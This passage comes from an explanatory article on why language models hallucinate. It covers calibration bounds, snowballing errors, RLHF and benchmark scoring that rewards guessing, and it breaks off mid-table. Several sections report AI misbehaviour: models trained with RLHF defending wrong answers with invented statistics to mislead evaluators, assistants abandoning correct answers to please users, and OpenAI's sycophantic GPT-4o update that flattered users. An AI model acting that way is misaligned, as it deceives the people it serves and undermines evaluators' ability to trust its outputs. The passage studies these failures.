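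This kind of learning needs a lot of data. The number of examples required grew as the number of symbols to the power 2.26, so doubling the symbols required almost five times as many examples. Increasing the model's size from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters did not change the exponent. Writing out the intermediate values reduced the exponent for three-step questions from 2.58 to 1.76.

The researchers also found that pairs of symbols with the same intermediate value produced similar activations inside the model, and interventions confirmed that the model used these activations to reach its answer. A model that could generalise only by pattern matching had therefore learned to compute an intermediate result. It can be described both as substituting fragments familiar from its training data and as working the answer out in internal steps.

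The two descriptions are therefore compatible inside the coverage. Outside it, a model needs something more. Chang and colleagues suggest that it could use a property that holds for every input, such as the fact that the order of the numbers doesn't matter in addition. It could also reuse one operation in several places, as with the rule for carrying, which is the same in every column. Their random tables ruled out both options, but ordinary arithmetic allows them.

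A model can combine retrieval and derivation in long multiplication. It may recall that 6 × 5 is 42 in base 7, but it still has to put the digits in the right columns and carry correctly to get a product it has never seen.

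## Why do language models make things up?

A language model can't calculate a stranger's birthday or recall one that was missing from its training text, but it can still write a date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

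### Confabulation, lying and copied errors

Confabulation, or hallucination, is any false or unsupported content that a model fluently presents as fact. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation" more narrowly, for cases where the model lacks the knowledge to answer and its answers are arbitrary or change between attempts. The three birthdays fit both definitions, but an unfounded claim that a model repeats every time may fit only the broader one.

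A model can confabulate without lying in the ordinary sense, which means saying something one believes to be false in order to deceive. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions a weaker sense, in which a model lies if it contradicts its training data. In that sense, a model trained only on true statements lies whenever it states a falsehood, whether or not it intends to deceive.

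Models also copy errors from their training text. Researchers call these imitative falsehoods. Better training data would reduce them, but it would not remove confabulation, because the main mathematical results about confabulation hold even if the training text contains no errors.

### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage she forecasts. Someone who forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every day is also calibrated, so calibration doesn't require much knowledge.

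A language model can have calibrated token probabilities and still write mostly gibberish, as old trigram models did when they predicted each word from the two before it. Kalai and Vempala therefore define calibration over claims, however a model words them. A model is calibrated if all the claims that it generates with a probability of one in a million also have an average probability of one in a million in the kind of text it learned from, and if the same holds at every other probability.

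Next-token training pushes models towards calibration. Suppose a model gives 70 per cent of its probability to a set of texts that make up 60 per cent of real text. Scaling the probabilities in that set down to total 60 per cent, and the rest up to total 40 per cent, would lower the average −ln probability of a text by about 0.023. Training adjusts the model to lower this average, so it should remove the mismatch if the model is flexible enough. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This is only indirect evidence about calibration on factual claims, because choosing among four letters is much simpler than writing facts.

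### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model must make things up at a certain rate about arbitrary facts. These are facts, such as birthdays, that the model can't work out from any rule or pattern.

Suppose the training text contains a billion statements of birthdays, and 20 per cent of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that the rest don't mention that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source therefore has about a 20 per cent chance of giving the birthday of someone whose birthday isn't in the training text. This method of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.

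A model that only repeated birthdays from its training data would put all its probability on them, although they account for only 80 per cent of real statements, so it would be miscalibrated by 20 percentage points. A calibrated model has to put about 20 per cent of its probability on birthdays that were not in its training data. Its dates for these will be no better than random guesses, so about 364 in every 365 of these statements will be false. In total, about 19.9 per cent of its birthday statements will be false.

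The exact result allows for chance and for imperfect calibration. With n training documents, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with at least 99 per cent probability:

rate of false claims ≥ seen-once rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true claims / possible false claims) − 7/√n

The seen-once rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. The third term is tiny for claims such as who ate what, where and when, because there are far more false combinations than true ones. But a birthday has only 364 false alternatives, which makes the term 300/364, or 0.82. The bound then falls below zero, so it gives no minimum.

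Kalai and colleagues' 2025 version works much better for birthdays. It also covers prompts and training text that includes "I don't know". For N training examples, the bound is

error rate ≥ seen-once rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

For a perfectly calibrated model and a seen-once rate of 20 per cent, this guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7 per cent with a million examples and 18.9 per cent with a billion. They also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate as low as about the seen-once rate, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum.

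Both bounds assume that the unseen facts follow no pattern. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can correctly guess tomorrow's lunch. Kalai and Vempala also proved a version that assumes less about the unseen facts. But as *Innovation* (2026) points out, that bound becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough compared with the number of unseen claims per fact.

The minimum rate of made-up facts depends on the type of fact. Country capitals appear repeatedly in the training text, so almost none are seen only once, and models rarely get them wrong. If half of all posts about people's lunches contain facts that appear only once in the training text, about half of what a calibrated model writes about lunches will be false. Arithmetic follows rules, so the argument gives no reason to expect errors there.

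Models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles. These inventions are harder to explain by the seen-once rate, which is probably low because most publications appear in several places, such as citations, catalogues and their authors' web pages. Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes, such as a model's limited capacity to store titles. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that follow-up experiments largely support the link between confabulation, the seen-once rate and calibration.

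### Why writing true text is at least as hard as recognising it

The 2025 paper also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. It compares writing valid text with judging whether a given text is valid.

In the judging test, half the items are valid texts, which appear in proportion to how often they occur in real text. The other half are errors, all equally likely. The language model acts as the judge by accepting any text to which it gives a probability above 1/F, where F is the number of possible false texts. If V is the number of valid texts, then

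error rate ≥ 2 × judging error − V/F − δ

- The error rate is the probability that the model writes a false text.
- The judging error is the share of test items that it misjudges.
- V/F is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is the difference between how often the model writes texts that it would accept and how often such texts occur in reality. It measures miscalibration at a single threshold.

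The proof assumes error-free training text and a finite set of plausible texts. It requires no particular kind of neural network.

For example, suppose the only possible texts are birthday statements about 100 people who come up equally often, and the model has learned 80 of the birthdays. There are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones. A calibrated model gives the true statement about each of those 80 people a probability of 1 per cent. It spreads the other 20 per cent evenly over the 7,300 possible statements about the remaining people, so each gets 1 in 36,500. This is just below the threshold of 1 in 36,400, so the judge rejects all 7,300, including the 20 that are true. Those 20 make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, or 10 per cent of the whole test.

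The table compares this model with one that only ever states the 80 birthdays it knows.

| | Calibrated model | Model that states only known birthdays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × judging error | 20% | 20% |
| V/F | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| δ | 0% | 20% |
| Minimum error rate | 19.7% | None |
| Actual error rate | 19.9% | 0% |

The second model judges no better than the first but makes no errors, because it has given up calibration.

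The inequality holds because each kind of mistake by the judge implies errors by the model. If the judge accepts a false text, the model gives that text a probability above 1/F, which is more than twice its share of the test. If the judge rejects true texts, calibration requires the model to give the rejected texts, as a group, the same probability they have in reality. Nearly all the texts in that group are false, so most of what the model writes from it will be false.

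A model can also be a poor judge because it is unsuited to the task. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it. In "She lost it and was completely out of her mind", it has to choose between "her" and "his" based on "out of" alone, so it must be wrong at least half the time if both are equally common. Counting letters is hard for language models partly because they process text as tokens, which can contain several letters. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts. The company's reasoning model R1, which spells the word out first, reliably gets such questions right.

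### Whether token-by-token writing matters

Both bounds concern the probabilities of complete claims or texts, however a model produces them, so neither depends on writing one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues think that, statistically, writing token by token matters no more than the fact that people speak one word at a time.

A model trained to match how often sentences occur can make things up even if it drafts whole sentences at once. Some researchers blame openings that a model can't finish truthfully, such as "Adam Kalai was born on", which needs a date. But a model that drafted the whole sentence at once would also have to choose a date. This is a problem for LeCun's diagnosis, because an energy-based model that matched the same text equally well would make up about as many birthdays.

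The argument does not account for how much computation is needed. Kalai and Vempala accept that transformers may produce text that leaves them no good way to continue, because they can do only limited computation before each token.

### Is confabulation inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to prove that no language model can avoid confabulation entirely. They define the truth as a computable function that gives the correct output for every input, and they say a model hallucinates if its output differs from the function's on any input.

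The proof uses a diagonal argument. It takes a list of every possible model and a list of questions, then defines the correct answers so that the first model gets the first question wrong, the second model gets the second question wrong, and so on.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
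| Truth | No | Yes | No |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once. A program could compute these truths by running the models and reversing their answers.

The proof shows that no model can be right about every computable function. It applies to any computer program that tries to answer everything, so it gives no reason to prefer another architecture. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the result to mean that models need outside help, such as a search system. But a model combined with a search program is also a computable system, so the proof applies to it too.

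*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, a 2025 reply, argues that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of confabulation can be made as small as one likes. A model may still be wrong on infinitely many inputs, but those inputs almost never occur. For example, most users would never notice if a model failed on every prompt longer than a million words.

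Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of the items appears only once, however large the collection grows. For text, this share may fall only slowly as more data is added, because new text keeps introducing new people and events.

Kalai and colleagues have a different reason for rejecting the claim that confabulation is inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions it covers, say "I don't know" to the rest, and so never confabulate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also concludes that confabulation is avoidable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

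These conclusions conflict mainly because the papers define hallucination differently. In Xu and colleagues' formal world, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it is the correct output, while Kalai and colleagues count it as valid. Kalai and colleagues' minimum error rate applies to calibrated models straight after next-token training, and later training can reduce errors by making a model less calibrated. They blame much of the remaining error on tests that reward guessing.

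### Familiar and unfamiliar names

To decline to answer at the right time, a model needs an internal signal of what it has learned. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) found one using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into separate patterns. Some patterns indicated that the model recognised a name, such as an athlete's or a film's, and others that it did not.

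Changing these patterns affected whether a chat model refused to answer. The patterns were already present in the base model, before its chat training, so that training seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism. The patterns also disrupted the attention that normally carries facts about a name to the position where the model writes its answer.

Lindsey and colleagues described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that planned the rabbit couplet. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact asked for, the mechanism misfires and the model makes up a plausible answer instead of declining.

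A language model may be more likely to make things up about a partly familiar subject than about a completely unknown one. For example, a historian can be mentioned in thousands of documents while her birthday appears in only one. Her name then looks familiar to the model, but the model is likely to get her birthday wrong.

### When one false statement leads to another

The failure most closely tied to writing from left to right is snowballing, in which a model commits to a wrong answer early and then makes up support for it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested this on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions.

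- Is this number prime? (The numbers were all primes between 1,000 and 20,000.)
- Was there ever a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college? (There never was.)
- Can a traveller get from one city to another using a list of 12 flights? (No route existed.)

These questions usually take several steps to answer, but the models answered first and explained afterwards. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.7 per cent of GPT-4's answers and 98.4 per cent of ChatGPT's. GPT-4 got only 16.6 per cent of the questions right, and ChatGPT got 39.9 per cent.

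The model followed every wrong answer with a justification. For example, GPT-4 answered that 10,733 is not prime and gave the factorisation 3 × 3,577, which actually equals 10,731. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, GPT-4 answered no. In these separate checks, ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of its false claims and GPT-4 87 per cent.

Many of the false claims therefore did not come from a simple lack of knowledge. Once "No" was in the text, a false factorisation continued it more coherently than an admission that the number was prime. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains snowballing similarly, arguing that false text strengthens learned associations with further false text.

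The percentages may be misleading. Every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a model's tendency to say yes or no could greatly raise or lower its score. The claims in the separate checks were also all false, so a model that tended to say no would seem good at recognising its mistakes.

Asking the models to think step by step helped a great deal. They made no errors on the senator questions, at most 10 per cent on the primes and at most 30 per cent on the flights. But when GPT-4 still gave a wrong answer, the error had usually snowballed from a mistake in its reasoning. Making the sampling more random didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on examples that correct a wrong solution, and reasoning models now often write such corrections.

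Snowballing may also affect longer factual texts. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examined Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.28 times as likely straight after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, and in the largest it was 2.85 times as likely. The ratio still rose from 1.08 to 1.71 in answers that contained both kinds of claim, which should exclude topics the model knew nothing about.

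The paper concludes that gaps in a model's knowledge of a topic don't explain the effect, but they may explain part of it. A biography can move from a famous career to an obscure childhood, where the model is likely to get several claims in a row wrong. A higher ratio also doesn't mean larger models make more errors. If a model rarely errs after a correct claim, even a moderate risk of error after a false one produces a high ratio.

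A model can avoid some snowballing, in which it makes further false claims to support a wrong answer, by working out the answer before stating it. It can do this while still writing one token at a time. This does little when the model is asked for a birthday that wasn't in its training data, because it can't work out the date by reasoning.

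## How much does human feedback reduce these failures?

Training on human feedback is one way to teach a model to say that it doesn't know something it can't work out, such as a stranger's birthday. In 2023 LeCun accepted that such training would reduce made-up content, but not that it would fix the problem. Most measurements since then show some reduction, though people's ratings often account for only part of it.

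### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-stage method OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts. GPT-3 then learned from a set of about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, through ordinary next-token training.
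2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons between pairs. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer in a pair a contractor would prefer.
3. The language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more probable.

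The reward model gives each answer a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two of these numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the formula gives a 73 per cent probability that a contractor will prefer A. The loss is −ln of the probability given to the contractor's actual choice, which is 0.31 for A and 1.31 for B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss. The contractors' judgements are noisy, since InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only 73 per cent of the time.

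The third stage includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the reward model may overrate strange text that no contractor ever judged. Leaving aside an optional term that preserves older skills, the language model maximises the average of

r(answer) − β × ln(new probability of the answer / starting probability)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

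Training on human feedback can turn raters' mild preference into a strong tendency in the model. For example, if the model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers and raters prefer the first 60 per cent of the time, training can make the model give the first answer much more than 60 per cent of the time.

| β | How often the trained model gives the first answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
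| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

The formula also explains why LeCun calls this training a soft constraint. The factor e^(r/β) can be tiny but is never zero, so the training makes bad answers rarer but not impossible.

The raters are often language models rather than people. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of how language models pick up a turn of phrase, examined four open sets of comparisons. People rated 7,000 pairs in one set and 22,000 in another, GPT-4 rated 61,000 in a third, and GPT-4o rated 270,000 in the fourth.

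### The effect on made-up content

Ouyang and colleagues measured how often models made up content on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a text. GPT-3 did so in 41 per cent of cases and InstructGPT in 21 per cent.

That comparison measures the combined effect of the demonstrations and the ratings. In the paper's chart, models trained only on demonstrations made things up less often than models also trained with reinforcement learning. The ratings therefore don't explain the improvement, and may have reversed part of it. One possible reason is that the researchers prioritised helpfulness during training and asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

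The InstructGPT paper also reports results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. According to its introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the results section describes the improvements as small, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. The difference was clearer when the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure. The models trained with feedback tended to do so, and GPT-3 was worse at it.

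OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) separates the stages of training a little better. Before feedback training, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and afterwards it was much better. For example, it chose "Yes, you can teach an old dog new tricks" over the proverb. OpenAI did not check whether the feedback data contained TruthfulQA questions. GPT-4 also scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy, but this is a comparison between two models, so it doesn't measure the effect of feedback.

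*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found the opposite. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25 per cent across the models tested, although a chart caption in the same paper calls the decrease slight. Most of the drop occurred during the demonstration stage. What people demonstrate and reward therefore seems to matter more than whether a model goes through RLHF.

A better score on TruthfulQA is weak evidence that a model invents fewer birthdays. Raters can easily recognise and penalise a false proverb copied from the training text, but most couldn't tell that an invented date was wrong.

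### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

In a lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, argued that demonstrations can themselves cause confabulation. Berkeley News presents the lecture as a podcast in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

Suppose a contractor writes a correct answer to a question about an obscure novelist's birthplace but can't tell whether the model has the fact stored. If it does, training on this answer teaches it to state facts it has stored. If it doesn't, training still raises the probability of naming a town, so the model learns to name one whether or not it has any basis for doing so. Writing "I don't know" instead risks teaching a model that has the fact to withhold it.

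Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because it scores the model's own answers. If a wrong answer earns a lower reward than abstaining, the model can learn to answer when its internal signals indicate knowledge and to abstain otherwise. According to The Decoder, Schulman described one type of confabulation as pattern completion, in which the model fails to express its uncertainty. Such training should reduce this type of confabulation.

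Gekhman and colleagues tested the first half of the argument in 2024, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sorted factual questions by whether a model could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on sets with different shares of unfamiliar facts. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, it made more errors about facts it had known before. Stopping training early prevented most of these added errors.

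The experiment shows that training on unfamiliar facts can make a model less accurate, which is close to what Schulman predicted. But it trained the model only on demonstrations, so it didn't test whether reinforcement learning restores the lost accuracy.

*Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) trained a reward model to prefer a reply that expressed uncertainty when the language model didn't know the answer, and a factual reply when it did. The reward model quickly became accurate in both cases. The paper suggests it may draw on the internal knowledge of the language model it was built from, which fits the evidence that models have separate internal patterns for familiar and unfamiliar names. Language models trained with this reward improved on most of the benchmarks tested.

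In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian and colleagues trained a model without human raters. They had the model write several texts on the same subject and ranked them automatically, either by checking the claims against reference articles or by measuring the model's own confidence in them. The model then learned from pairs of better and worse texts. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a factual error rate 58 per cent lower in biographies and 40 per cent lower in answers to medical questions than Llama 2's chat version, which was trained with human feedback. The learning method resembles human feedback training, but the improvement came from a signal that tracked factual accuracy more closely than people's general preferences do.

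### Why calibration gets worse

After feedback training, GPT-4 was more truthful on TruthfulQA but less calibrated. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. Its knowledge hardly changed, with an average score across a set of exams of 73.7 per cent before the training and 74.0 per cent after.

A model can lose calibration without losing accuracy. Suppose it gives option B a probability of 60 per cent on a group of questions, and B is right on 60 per cent of them. If training raises the probability to 98 per cent, the model's top answer and its score stay the same, but the probability no longer matches how often the model is right. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites earlier work that describes this effect as a collapse of the model's output distribution.

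Losing calibration isn't always bad because, as Kalai and Vempala proved, a calibrated model has to make up some arbitrary facts. A model's calibration score can get worse when probability moves from invented birthdays to "I don't know", which makes the model more truthful. The score can also get worse when probability moves from many invented birthdays to a single one, which makes the model more confident but no more truthful.

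The chat format may add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which models trained to follow instructions were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the user.

One proposed remedy is to add a penalty for misplaced confidence to the reward. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests

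−|p − c|

where p is the probability the model gives its chosen answer, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This formula has a flaw. For a model that is right 70 per cent of the time, a confidence of 0.7 costs 0.42 on average, while complete confidence costs only 0.30, so the penalty would encourage overconfidence. Squaring the difference fixes this, because a confidence of 0.7 then costs 0.21 and complete confidence still costs 0.30. Either version needs to know the right answer, which is usually unavailable for open-ended questions.

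### What raters like

Raters have limited time and can reward only what they notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, long or sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear).

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues tested five chat assistants and found that they often changed their answers to suit the user, for example by giving up a correct answer when the user questioned it. In existing data comparing pairs of answers, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

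Reward models also favour answers that express high confidence, whatever their quality, according to a 2024 finding by Leng and colleagues cited in *Calibrating the Evaluator* (2026). Adjusting the reward models for this reduced the language model's calibration error without lowering its accuracy, so the bias can be at least partly corrected.

Some ratings may not express a stable opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. But these were judgements about values, and raters may be more consistent about facts they can check.

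In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Before release, automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term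 feedback.

The users in the trial liked the same qualities that the new reward favoured, so their approval was poor evidence that the training had gone well. Contractors who follow written instructions and compare answers carefully may avoid some of these mistakes. OpenAI's account therefore shows that human feedback can make a model worse, but not that it always does.

### Were raters approving more wrong answers?

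Wen and colleagues tested whether feedback training makes errors harder for people to detect. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval after training | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
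|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The trained models became better at defending wrong answers, for example with invented statistics. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 27 per cent of the full set. The program the model wrote before training passed 58 per cent and was easier to recognise as wrong. In the programming task, the training reward came from automatic tests chosen to imitate human checking, so only the first two rows involve a reward learned from people's judgements.

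*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) re-examined a paper that readers had taken as evidence about ordinary feedback training. The original set-up was unusual. Chandna and colleagues found that the training program had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable from what remained, and the reward models hadn't seen the passages at all. A model trained this way can learn to sound right but not to be right. When they repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

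They then repeated the second experiment in the table with full passages, a newer model and a chain of thought. Accuracy was 49 per cent before feedback training and 72 per cent after it, where guessing would give 50. This is one of the clearest recent before-and-after comparisons, and it shows that a reward model trained on general human preferences can make a model more accurate when the evidence is available.

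The replication covered one of the three experiments and included no human evaluators. When the researchers reintroduced the cuts, the newer model's accuracy was still near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result may therefore depend on details of the model and its training as well as on the missing text.

Wen and colleagues replied in a second publication of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They said that many companies also shorten texts during training, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check long documents. The second point is a good one for answers that cite obscure sources. The numbers in the table show what can happen when neither the model nor the reward model has access to the truth, but they don't measure how often ordinary feedback training misleads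 people.

### Planning and reasoning

The evidence that human feedback improves planning is weaker. GPT-4's average exam score rose by only 0.3 percentage points after feedback training, and OpenAI concluded that its exam performance came mainly from next-token training. The exams include mathematics and other questions that take several steps, though they aren't planning problems.

Chat models remained poor planners. GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4.1 on Corrêa and colleagues' planning problems, an improvement the researchers credit to training on problems that require reasoning. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one kind of training, but it gives no evidence that ratings of chat answers were responsible.

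Human ratings are poorly suited to planning because a person reading a 200-action plan would have to track every block to notice that action 143 is impossible. A verifier finds the mistake immediately, and its result can be used directly in training. On look-ahead, Maar and colleagues found that hints of a coming rhyme were generally stronger in models trained to follow instructions. That training usually combines demonstrations with ratings, so the finding doesn't show which of them helped.

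Human feedback can improve reasoning more when people judge one step at a time. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. They trained a reward model on these judgements and used it to pick the best of 1,860 attempted solutions to each of 500 test problems. It picked a correct solution 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct and 70 per cent for a majority vote.

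The human judgements improved the selection of solutions, but Lightman and colleagues did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the result is for the model and the reward model combined. The method also requires that a competent person can check a step from what is already on the page, which is possible in mathematics but not for most factual claims.

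## Can any training remove made-up content altogether?

Human feedback training usually leaves some probability, though possibly a tiny one, on every false answer the model could have given before. A model can avoid false answers entirely by declining every question, so the practical question is how many right answers it has to give up to avoid the wrong ones.

### Why some probability remains

The reweighting of answers by e^(r/β) follows from the feedback objective, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of

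r(y) − β ln(p(y)/p₀(y))

where p₀(y) and p(y) are an answer's probabilities before and after training, and r(y) is its reward. To find the best p, define

p\*(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes these probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result turns the objective into

β ln Z − β × (average of ln(p(y)/p\*(y)))

The first term doesn't depend on p. The average in the second term is never negative and is zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* is the best solution.

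Suppose a model gives a false answer 30 per cent of the time, the true answer earns a reward of 1, the false one earns −1, and β is 0.5.

| Answer | Before | e^(r/β) | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.7 | 7.389 | 5.172 | 99.2% |
| False | 0.3 | 0.135 | 0.041 | 0.8% |

This remaining probability doesn't have to matter. With β at 0.1, the false answer's probability falls to about one in a billion. A program that always writes the most probable token would never give a one-token answer with a probability of 0.8 per cent.

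A bigger problem is that the reward has to distinguish true answers from false ones. If raters can't tell which of two birthdays is right, both get the same reward and the false one stays at 30 per cent, whatever β is.

### Tests that reward guessing

A very low error rate can mean that a model declines almost every question it can't answer. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest "hallucination rate", 1 per cent, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall. The model is too small to store many facts.

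Most tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average, and "I don't know" is worth zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score an honest "I don't know" below an answer with made-up content. The researchers argue that adding more tests for confabulation won't help much while a model loses points on all the others by admitting uncertainty.

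Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold t in the instructions. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its average score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, but that contradicts its own formula.) An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, and one with a 70 per cent chance loses 0.2, so the model should decline.

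In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model has a 98 per cent chance of being right on each of 50 questions, an 80 per cent chance on each of 20 and a 20 per cent chance on each of the other 30. The table gives the average results if the model knows these probabilities.

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 71 | 29 | 71 | −16 |
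| The 70 with at least an 80% chance | 65 | 5 | 65 | 50 |
| The 50 with a 98% chance | 49 | 1 | 49 | 46 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Declining the 30 hardest questions avoids 24 wrong answers and loses only 6 right ones, but avoiding the last wrong answer loses 49 right ones. No scoring rule changes this, because a model can't identify in advance which of the answers that are 98 per cent likely to be right will be wrong. To remove the last errors, training has to improve the model's knowledge or make it decline every question it can't answer with certainty.

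Some school and university entrance exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties. Stating the threshold matters because a hospital and a quiz player would choose different ones. If the instructions give the threshold, the same model can be the best for both. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioural calibration" for this ability to adjust to the threshold. Researchers can test it by comparing error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model how confident it is as a percentage.

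### Training models to abstain

Training can also use a reward that penalises errors. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile when the model is more than 50 per cent confident. It used GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others on the same question.

Suppose one attempt at a question abstains and another gives a wrong answer. If both earn −1, training favors neither. With the three-level reward, the abstention scores higher. But if a third attempt is right, it raises the average reward, and the abstention can fall below that average. Training therefore encourages abstaining mainly on questions the model can't answer.

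The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions that it had to answer from memory.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
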